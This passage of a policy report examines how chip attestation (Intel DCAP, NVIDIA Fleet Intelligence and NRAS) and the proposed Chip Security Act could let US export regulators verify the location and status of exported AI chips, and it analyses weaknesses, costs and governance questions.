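| Running the verifier | Intel | Anyone |
| Approving software at launch | Intel | The machine's owner |

AMD, Intel's main competitor in server processors, has a similar arrangement. It issues certificates for its processors' signing keys through an online Key Distribution Service, and customers or third parties can check the evidence themselves. The signing key depends on both the firmware version and a secret in the chip, so a machine needs a new certificate after a security update. AMD, like Intel, therefore still issues the certificates even when it has no part in the check.

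The survey *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) presents DCAP as a way for verifiers to avoid external dependencies during attestation, and another survey, *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), describes the protocol as essentially decentralised. These descriptions are fair for a single check but not for a verifier that has to work for years. Fortanix, which sells enclave software, observes that every verifier of Intel platforms ultimately relies on Intel's root certificate.

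One customer noticed this when a certificate was about to expire. Kimura, of Datachain, asked on Intel's forum whether Intel would replace the certificate behind its patch-level data before 21 May 2025. Datachain ran its own attestation system and strictly enforced expiry dates, so without a replacement it would eventually have had to accept expired data or reject sound machines. An Intel moderator replied that the company had issued a new certificate that day.

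Operators also have to keep up with changes to Intel's certificate service. Intel planned to close two old versions of the interface on 31 October 2025, then postponed this to 30 April 2026 (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*) and later to 13 May (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*). Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows version of its attestation software by the end of 2026, though this doesn't affect Linux. A government running its own verifier would need staff to follow such notices, even if it owned all the equipment.

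An organisation can further reduce its dependence on Intel by using its own keys. According to Intel's licensing guidance, anyone who can securely place a key in an enclave can build an attestation system on it. BIS could check a server once with Intel's certificate at delivery, install its own key in an enclave on the server and use that key for later checks. Intel warns that a security update may require the organisation to install a new key. BIS would still depend on the processor to keep the key secret.

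### The closure of the old service

By November 2023, Intel was warning users about the future of the EPID service. It restricted the test environment from 29 September 2024 and discontinued the service, including every version of its interface, on 2 April 2025. Intel explained that many processors that used the service were past their support period, and that newer products worked only with DCAP.

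Intel recommended that users move to DCAP or to Intel Trust Authority, its newer online verifier. Intel had not intended in 2018 to build a service on DCAP, but it later changed its plan. This time, customers did not have to use Intel's service. Some still prefer to have Intel do the verification. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of independently owned machines that sends its processor evidence to Trust Authority. Two of its authors work for Intel.

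The cost of migration depended heavily on the hardware. Intel lists the Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 series as supporting both EPID and DCAP. Their owners could keep their processors, but they had to replace the software that produced and checked quotes, and either maintain a cache or use someone else's verifier. Third-generation Xeon Scalable processors had never supported EPID, so the closure did not affect them. Older processors without Flexible Launch Control could not use DCAP, so an owner who still needed remote attestation would have had to buy a newer machine. Intel's closure notice doesn't estimate any of these costs.

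When the service closed, the older processors kept working, but relying parties could no longer check them. Another company couldn't simply take over the service, because Intel had not published the group keys and the quotes were encrypted for Intel. Closing DCAP's certificate service would have a milder effect. Verifiers could still check signatures with stored certificates, but they would receive no new revocations or patch-level data, and their existing data would expire.

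For a governed chip, this difference could decide whether an export condition remains enforceable. A licence might require the Malaysian company to keep proving that it still has a chip for as long as it owns the chip, but the chipmaker might end support after some years. If only the chipmaker could check the evidence, the owner would be unable to comply once the chipmaker closed its service. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the chipmaker to publish what other verifiers need, or to deposit the necessary keys with someone who could take over.

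### How verifiers treat unpatched machines

When Intel fixes a flaw that affects enclaves, it releases an update and publishes new patch-level data in a process called Trusted Computing Base recovery. The new data changes the status of processors without the update to "out of date." This is far less severe than revoking a key, because a lawful owner can restore the processor's status by installing the update and, where necessary, obtaining a new certificate.

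A fully updated processor can still receive a warning. For some flaws, for example, a machine gets the status "configuration needed" if it has hyper-threading switched on, which lets one processor core work on two tasks at once. Another status means the program in the enclave needs protective changes, but Intel's data cannot show whether the developer has made them. The verifier then has to inspect the program or accept the risk.

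The old service let Intel set the date from which missing updates would count against a machine, and change it for everyone. Sahira_Intel announced in a forum notice, *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, that Intel was postponing enforcement of a set of updates from 2022. Some of the affected products had functional problems, and Intel's partners had given feedback. The new target was no later than 18 April 2023.

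DCAP lets each verifier choose between two dates. It can request the new data as soon as Intel discloses the flaw, or it can use the default setting and receive the same data 12 months later. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives these dates for three recent rounds:

| Recovery round | Available on request | Supplied by default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
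| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Round 21 covers only TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), a newer Intel technology that protects a whole virtual machine instead of one program. Suppose the Malaysian company has a TDX server with every update except the one from February 2026. Until 10 February 2027, a verifier with the default setting would treat the server as up to date, while one that requested the early data would treat it as out of date, even though both would be using genuine data from Intel. An export rule would have to specify the setting, or a company could pass at one verifier and fail at another on the same day.

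The delay gives users time to install updates. Intel warns that immediate enforcement could deny service to a large share of a relying party's users. Operators can also create their own grace period by keeping the previous data in their cache while they update their machines. Intel notes that this gives every workload the same grace period and works only until the stored data expires. If the Malaysian company ran the cache, it could use this method to postpone a bad result, so BIS should get the patch-level data directly from Intel and choose the grace period itself.

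Mistakes in the chipmaker's software can still affect an independent verifier. From round 18, Intel's verification library could return an incomplete list of the security advisories that applied to a machine. The main status remained accurate, but a verifier whose policy depended on particular advisories could have missed one. Intel released a fix in late 2025. An agency could avoid such shared errors by writing its own verification software, but it would then have to find its own bugs.

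### Recovery after someone steals a key

A stolen attestation key is more serious than a missing patch, because the thief can forge evidence with it. Research in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a machine can compromise its attestation keys, and in an export case the suspected smuggler usually has that access.

Under DCAP, Intel can respond by adding the affected processor's certificate to a revocation list. Customers also need to know when Intel would do this and whether the processor could ever become trustworthy again. In the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a user named Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supported, how long they took and when verifiers would start rejecting the stolen key. Elod was particularly worried about second-hand processors, because someone could have copied the key months or years before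 the buyer installed the machine. The forum page shows no replies.

A regulator cannot assume that the chipmaker will find out about a stolen key, let alone revoke it quickly. BIS could add the processor to its own blacklist without waiting for Intel, but it would still need a reason to suspect theft. Quotes arriving from one processor in two places at once would be a strong warning. A careful smuggler could avoid this by using the stolen key only in Malaysia and never asking the diverted processor to attest again. The quotes would then look normal, and an inspector would have to visit the data centre to find that the processor was gone.

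## NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence as evidence for American export audits

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The software sends evidence from the GPUs to NRAS, a verifier that NVIDIA built to reassure its customers. NRAS will therefore supply part of the evidence when American officials audit these neoclouds.

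### From optional software to a requirement

NVIDIA first presented the software in December 2025 as a maintenance tool, an "opt-in" service that customers would install themselves to find overheating or failing GPUs. It added that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switch. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), Reuters reported that month that NVIDIA could also estimate which country a chip was in from how long the chip took to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA was reluctant to confirm this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling* mentions confidential demonstrations of the feature, but NVIDIA's spokesperson spoke only of monitoring the "health and inventory" of GPUs.

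NVIDIA then made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free of charge. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that, by November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. It was unclear whether existing partners also had to enrol.

The announcement of 30 November went further and covered neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA's statement that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits." NVIDIA also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), nobody outside the company yet knows when the requirement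 starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses.

Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an opt-in tool would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement resolves this objection for neoclouds, but not for other buyers. An investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, summarised by Tom's Hardware, found that restricted GPUs had reached China through research initiatives and shell companies, which would not normally count as neoclouds.

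### How a GPU's record would reach an inspector

NVIDIA explained most of the process in a technical post in May. For the Malaysian cloud company, it would run like this:

1. The company installs an agent, a small program, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent collects data on the server, its GPUs and its network connections, and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It cannot change any settings, and NVIDIA has published its source code.
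2. Once a day, or whenever the company asks for a check, the agent obtains signed evidence from each GPU that supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence.
3. NRAS compares this evidence with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.
4. The company sees the results on a dashboard, next to an inventory of its GPUs.
5. The company downloads a report and gives it to BIS during an audit.

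The fifth step is partly an inference, because NVIDIA's May post describes downloadable reports but doesn't mention BIS. The November announcement does mention BIS audits, but it doesn't describe the documents auditors will receive.

The company under audit controls both the beginning and the end of this process:

| Step | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the agent | The cloud company | It can leave some servers out |
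| Collecting unsigned data, such as temperatures | The cloud company | It can alter the agent to send false readings |
| Signing the evidence | The GPU, with a key that NVIDIA certified | A thief with the key can sign for an absent GPU |
| Checking the evidence | NVIDIA | BIS sees only the result |
| Preparing the report | The cloud company | It can omit or edit entries |

NVIDIA's post does not mention a signature on the downloaded report. BIS could get the records directly from NVIDIA instead of relying on the company's copy, preferably with the signed NRAS tokens they are based on. BIS would also need NVIDIA's sales records, because a GPU that the company never enrolled would not appear in its inventory.

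The tool could be most useful during a site visit. In a case brought in March 2026, US prosecutors allege that smugglers deceived inspectors with replica servers. According to Exame, the prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks. The court has not ruled on these allegations. A replica might satisfy an inspector who counts machines and reads their labels, but it couldn't sign a fresh attestation report. An inspector could ask for a check on the spot, then briefly disconnect a few servers to see whether the right entries disappeared from the dashboard.

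### Which chips the tool covers, and how it could locate them

NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud business, so this must be a small share of all GPUs in use. The figure also doesn't show how many of the covered GPUs are outside the United States or how many can attest.

Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, it therefore relies on unsigned data from the operator's own server. The H100 hardware itself is capable of attestation, since NVIDIA first opened its attestation services for that chip.

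This gap matters because the older chips are worth smuggling. C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs on regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, and Fleet Intelligence can monitor only the H100s. Smugglers apparently handle newer chips too. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, servers containing Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Fleet Intelligence could have checked those chips, but only while someone kept the agent running.

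It is less clear how the tool establishes a chip's location. NVIDIA's posts describe "compute zones", groups of servers a customer enrols at one site, and a zone might be just a label the customer chose. Measuring network delay would give BIS better evidence. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity.

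The time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds must come from a chip within

100 km × *t*

of the landmark. Suppose that a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 km. Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, is possible, but Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, is not. Much of Sumatra is also within the circle, so the result would show that the chip was not in China, but not that it was in the data centre named on the licence.

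The errors in this method run in only one direction. Congestion can delay a reply and make a lawful chip seem too far away, but a smuggler cannot make a signal from Shenzhen arrive faster than light allows. This protection depends on three conditions:

- The landmark has to measure the time itself, because the company could alter a measurement made by an agent on its own server.
- The chip has to sign a fresh nonce, or another machine nearby could answer for it.
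- The signature has to be quick, since every 10 milliseconds that the chip spends on it adds 1,000 km to the limit.

NVIDIA doesn't say in its posts whether Fleet Intelligence meets any of these conditions. Even if it meets all three, someone who extracted a GPU's key could answer from a server in Malaysia while the GPU worked in China.

### What NVIDIA can see

Published accounts disagree about whether NVIDIA would notice a diverted chip. Jacobs writes that NVIDIA can see when its chips appear where they are not permitted. TechCrunch, as quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported on 30 November that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and cannot identify smuggled stock on its own. Tom's Hardware claims only that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

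According to NVIDIA's own description, the agent streams data to a service that NVIDIA manages, and NRAS receives evidence that identifies each GPU. TechCrunch can therefore be right only about who is allowed to look at the data. Most likely, NVIDIA stores the data for its customers but does not routinely search it for smuggled chips. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes much the same arrangement, with data on an NVIDIA-managed platform that customers use to prepare evidence of compliance. NVIDIA does plan to use some of the data itself, since it says it will gather anonymous information about faults from all users.

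A rule about who may look at the data is easier to change than the software's design. NVIDIA could rewrite its terms of service, or a court could order it to search the data. BIS and NVIDIA's customers would both benefit from a written rule on who can search the data and whether NVIDIA must report a failed check.

TechCrunch's second point holds whatever the access rules are. A smuggled GPU that never runs the agent sends no data to anyone. If an enrolled GPU disappeared, NVIDIA could notice that it had stopped reporting, but someone would still have to find out why.

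### False failures and silent chips

NVIDIA's posts don't give a rate of false failures, but a simple calculation shows why BIS would need one. Suppose that Fleet Intelligence checks 100,000 genuine, unaltered GPUs every day and that one check in 100,000 fails by mistake. The expected number of false failures is

100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 a day, or 365 a year.

If the Malaysian company had 5,000 of these GPUs, it would have a false failure about once every 20 days. If BIS treated every failure as a sign of tampering, it would regularly accuse lawful owners.

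Repeating the check would remove most failures caused by random events, such as a brief network fault. If the second check had the same error rate and was independent of the first, the chance of two false failures in a row would be one in 10 billion. Across all 100,000 GPUs, this would happen about once every 270 years.

Repeating the attestation would not help if the cause of the failure persisted. For example, the memory repair that made genuine Hopper GPUs fail attestation would have produced the same mismatch every time until the owner updated the driver. An error in a published reference value could make thousands of GPUs fail on the same day. So after a second failure, BIS should check whether other GPUs with the same driver and firmware are also failing before it suspects the owner.

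A diverted GPU is more likely to stop reporting than to fail attestation, so ignoring missing reports would mean treating such GPUs as compliant. But if one GPU in 1,000 is switched off on a given day for ordinary reasons, 100 of the 100,000 will be silent, and ten diverted ones would be hard to pick out. Most lawful GPUs should return after a repair, so BIS could ask for an explanation only after, say, 14 days without a report. This would shorten the list but give a smuggler two weeks to move the chips.

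### Should a seller check its own customers?

NVIDIA is technically well placed to do this work because it already runs the services involved and knows who originally bought its products. Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and the agency would need time to build an equivalent service.

NVIDIA also has commercial reasons to prevent smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that NVIDIA stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after BIS tightened its rules in November. Losing sales in four countries would cost NVIDIA far more than losing one dishonest customer. The article also reports that S&P, a credit rating agency, was considering downgrading NVIDIA, partly because of the allegations that its chips had reached China.

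For any single order, however, NVIDIA earns more if the customer passes, and the customer and its suppliers also want a pass. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, as saying that the company would adopt the tool if this helped its customers get approval. His attitude is reasonable, but BIS is the only party to the audit with no financial interest in a pass.

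NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, illustrate the problem. C4ADS linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, and the US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Tim Teter, NVIDIA's general counsel, put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told Bloomberg that NVIDIA had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He has since testified that he learned of the listing only "sometime later".

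On 3 December 2026, Huang told senators that computers with NVIDIA chips had been smuggled into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said NVIDIA had no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that Teter had listed the company after NVIDIA could not inspect some shipments. Huang has also acknowledged an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, and he says he did not believe she was a spy.

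NVIDIA's chief executive publicly denied any diversion five months after the company's lawyers had stopped sales to a suspect customer, though these facts don't prove that NVIDIA ignored smuggling it knew about. The government acted more slowly than NVIDIA. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed only in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing*, about 17 months after Teter's decision.

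The conflict of interest probably affects the NRAS verdict least. NRAS makes the same comparison for every customer, and BIS could detect favouritism by obtaining a sample of the signed evidence and rechecking it with its own verifier. NVIDIA's staff have more discretion over other decisions they might face, such as whether to accept an excuse for a missing GPU, inspect a valuable customer's site or inform BIS. Outsiders cannot check those decisions by repeating them, so their quality depends on how independent the staff are.

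NVIDIA has changed its plans for who its compliance team reports to three times in two weeks. On 17 November, while Huang was out of office, the board set up an oversight committee for national security and export controls. NVIDIA said its compliance team would report to that committee and, for daily work, to the interim chief executive. When Huang returned on 23 November, the company promised a chief compliance officer who would report to the board's governance committee. A week later, it announced that the officer would report to both Huang and the board.

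John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that the role was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive", as Korea JoongAng Daily reports. This may be too harsh, because the officer will still have a line to the board, NVIDIA is considering outside candidates, and a chief executive needs to hear about compliance problems directly. The officer's independence will depend more on two things that the announced reporting lines leave open: who can dismiss the officer, and whether the officer can send BIS a finding that Huang would rather keep private.

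### Supply as a penalty

NVIDIA can penalise a customer without revoking any certificates. Revocation leaves a chip working, and the Fleet Intelligence agent cannot switch it off. Refusing to supply more chips can do greater damage to a company that wants to grow. NVIDIA Cloud Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so even losing that status would hurt.

NVIDIA and its sellers reportedly use this leverage for more than enrolment. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before NVIDIA allocates any GPUs. NVIDIA can also take chips back if their intended data centre falls behind schedule. NVIDIA declined to comment.

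These conditions cover who uses the chip, which attestation cannot. NVIDIA can ask about this through a customer list, though the neocloud could leave a name out.

Leverage over supply works only on companies that expect to buy again. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, and the shell companies disappear after the chips have gone to China. These shell companies have no reason to care about their partner status.

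Lawful companies may have a different problem, which is not knowing the rules. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA warned neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49%. But Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that sellers were refusing GPUs to neoclouds if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. The two limits may come from different sellers or dates, but a neocloud with 20% Chinese clients would meet only the 49% limit.

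A refusal to supply is also harder to contest than a revocation. The owner of a revoked chip can find out that NVIDIA revoked it, but a neocloud that receives fewer GPUs than it ordered may not be able to tell whether the cause was a false failure in Fleet Intelligence, an unwritten rule about its clients or an ordinary shortage.

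## A government agency as verifier: the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA set the terms of Fleet Intelligence and can change them at any time. Congress may soon pass a law on the same subject, the Chip Security Act. It would oblige the US Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to require some way to detect whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden countries.

The March and June 2026 House texts of the act leave most of the checking to companies rather than making BIS the verifier. The June text also allows the Commerce Department to check chips itself.

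### Progress through Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the act on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the act's full text to the House version of that bill.

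MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July, while the Senate could not agree to begin debate on its own version. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Trump administration had discussed the act and two related chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

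Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote on 4 December 2026 that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval negotiators needed to add the act to the final defence package on 3 December. Her sources said the three chip bills had changed very little. As of 4 December, Congress had not published or passed the package, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law and its final wording could still differ from the House texts.

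### What would count as a check

The June text covers AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not ordinary processors or network switches. Whenever someone exports such a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, a "chip security mechanism" must protect it. Four kinds qualify:

| Mechanism | Who carries it out | Must the chip sign anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | Not specified | No |
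| Periodic declarations that every chip is accounted for | A company with headquarters in the US, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable | No |
| Timed signals from a trusted landmark server | Not specified | Not stated, but the software or firmware must be secure |
| Any other method in which Commerce has "significant confidence" | Commerce decides | Commerce decides |

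The act calls the declarations "attestations", but it means statements by a company, not signed reports from a chip.

Commerce chooses among these mechanisms and may set different ones for different regions and companies. It could therefore accept audits alone, although supporters often describe the act as a tracking law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Representative John Moolenaar as saying that the act implements location verification. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the country should be tagged. These descriptions fit an earlier version better. The text that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 required a mechanism "that permits location verification".

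The declaration option matters most to American cloud companies. A US company with a data centre in Malaysia could act as its own verifier, as long as it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Malaysian company in the running example would first have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable. The June text applies the control condition only to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign company would have to prove.

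Audits have a different weakness, which Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*: "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler might have time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. Commerce could solve the problem by requiring surprise visits in its regulations, which nothing in the June text prevents.

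### Who reports a missing chip, and by when

The March text, which Rehman quotes, required a rule that BIS be notified whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. A missing report would count as a failure once the company had had reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. This would close the gap in Fleet Intelligence, where a diverted GPU can simply stop reporting.

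In the June text, however, the rule "may include" this duty but doesn't have to. If Commerce left it out, a company whose chips had vanished could wait for BIS to ask about them. The text also leaves Commerce to clarify who would have to report, which could be the chipmaker, the exporter or the cloud company.

Commerce also decides who holds the data. It may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user, and may demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement and with verifying a future treaty. If Commerce does not keep one, the data will stay with the companies that carry out the checks.

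The deadlines run from the day the act becomes law. The last column assumes that this happens on 31 December 2026:

| Step | Deadline in the June text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| The final rule appears and the first mechanisms become compulsory | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
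| Commerce completes its first assessment of possible improvements | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce may make improved mechanisms compulsory | 2 years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Rehman considers these periods far too long and notes that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms. Commerce could act sooner, since the periods are upper limits. But the first mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill is enacted, so a method that becomes practical in mid-2027 might have to wait for the second round.

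The requirement would also leave out many of the chips already abroad. It would apply to these chips only when someone re-exported them or transferred them within a country, although Commerce could still choose to verify their location.

### What BIS would need to run a verifier

The June text lets Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips in any manner it considers appropriate. That wording is broad enough to let BIS run its own verifier, but BIS would need much more than legal permission to do so.

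BIS would first need device certificates, reference values and revocations from every chipmaker whose products the act covers. The power to demand information extends to "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms", which might include reference values, but a chipmaker could argue that Congress granted this power only so that Commerce could maintain its record of chips. Each new version of the firmware also needs new reference values, so BIS would need a continuous supply of data from several companies. It would still rely on each company to certify its own chips.

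The software would be a smaller obstacle. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has published an open-source program called HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up), which checks the certificates that manufacturers issue for a computer and its TPM. If they satisfy the operator's policy, HIRS issues the computer a new certificate for later attestation. An agency using HIRS can therefore check the manufacturers' certificates once and then rely on its own.

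HIRS is a modest precedent for a BIS verifier. The NSA has described it as a proof of concept for testing and development, not production, and it works with TPMs instead of GPUs. BIS would have to add support for each chipmaker's reports and make the system reliable enough for companies to depend on. Publishing the code would let foreign governments inspect it, though many would hesitate to run software from an American intelligence agency.

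Staffing would be a bigger problem. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate of the March version, BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 each, they would cost

10 × $240,000 = $2.4 million a year,

and the office puts the total at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It expects these employees to write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Running a verifier is not on the list.

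Ten more employees would not be enough for BIS to run the verification service itself and do its other work under the act. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 employees on 40-hour weeks (168/40), or about five after holidays and sickness. Ten employees could therefore keep two people on duty around the clock, which would leave nobody to write the regulations or follow up failed checks. Congress could provide more money, or BIS could hire a contractor, but the estimate is based on BIS setting rules for checks that others carry out.

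A government service can also go offline in a government shutdown, a risk that companies do not share. The Congressional Budget Office notes that the spending depends on Congress approving the funds, and when Congress does not, much of the government closes. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days. If a BIS verifier had been offline throughout, a company that had to pass a check every seven days would have missed six checks. BIS could prevent this by classing the operators as essential staff or by automatically extending every valid pass until the service returned. An extension would protect lawful owners, but smugglers would know that nobody was checking.

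Finally, BIS would need legal authority to act on a failed check. Under the June text, violating the act counts as violating the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on export controls, so BIS could use its existing penalties. It could also refuse further licences and blacklist a chip in its appraisal policy. BIS could not itself revoke a device certificate, and the June text does not mention ordering a chipmaker to do so.

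A chip's owner might also object to an order of that kind by citing the June text, which states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which limits how a chip works outside a set area). A bank that wants confidential computing would refuse to use a chip with a revoked certificate, and the owner could argue that this is a hindrance. But the clause does not forbid Commerce to require such a mechanism, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

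### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his summary of their reaction in technical discussions: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

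Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. NVIDIA's later conduct is better evidence. The company promotes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify locations for BIS audits, so it can hardly maintain that all tracking is infeasible. But its promise does not show that the tool would defeat a determined smuggler, and the association's word "untested" still seems fair on that narrower point.

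The association's objection also matters less under the 2026 texts than it would have under the August 2025 version. Commerce could choose audits, which are feasible, and the June text does not direct it to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. NVIDIA and AMD nevertheless kept seeking changes to the act in September, according to a Politico report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The companies argued more generally that overly broad restrictions could push China to develop its own AI chips faster. This is a reason to doubt that export controls are wise, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can enforce them.

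### Chips that stay in place but serve a forbidden user

In November 2026, Commerce also issued a rule on remote access at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Eastland describes it as a first step toward blocking Chinese firms from using clusters of chips that could train advanced AI models. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the same defence package, includes provisions against Chinese AI firms remotely using chips in foreign data centres.

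Location checks cannot enforce such a rule. The Malaysian company could keep every chip in the licensed building and pass every check while a Chinese firm rented the chips over the internet. BIS would have to examine contracts, payments and customer records. It might also have to examine how many chips each tenant used at once, since the rule is aimed at clusters large enough for training.

As a verifier, BIS has advantages over a chipmaker. It can penalise a company for lying, and it can check a tenant's name against information from other agencies. NVIDIA has fewer ways to discover that a neocloud's customer is a front for someone else.

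But the Chip Security Act might not give BIS the names. The record that Commerce may keep would include each chip's "current end-user", which the June text does not define. The term could mean the Malaysian company that owns the chips or the tenant renting them that week. The second reading would make the record far more useful for enforcing the November rule, but it would also give an American agency the names of cloud customers around the world, most of whom have nothing to do with China.

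### Arguments over a state-run list

A government list could cover every manufacturer. NVIDIA's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed did not bind AMD or any other supplier, whereas a BIS listing would have applied to every exporter under US jurisdiction. But a common list has little value unless the agency acts promptly, and Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed long after NVIDIA had stopped selling to it. A rule requiring chipmakers to tell BIS when they stop supplying a customer over suspected diversion would help the agency act sooner.

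Supporters also expect verification to permit more exports. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the technology would let the US ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries without losing track of them. The version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on Rep. Huizenga's website made a similar argument, and under the June text, Commerce would recommend any export rules that it could relax. Malaysia could therefore gain from cooperating. But the act does not oblige Commerce to relax anything, so the Malaysian company would bear the cost of the checks before it knew whether it would benefit.

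Public accountability is another argument for an agency. Commerce would have to consult the public on its regulations and send Congress regular reports on how to improve the mechanisms. NVIDIA has no such duties when it changes its software or its terms of service.

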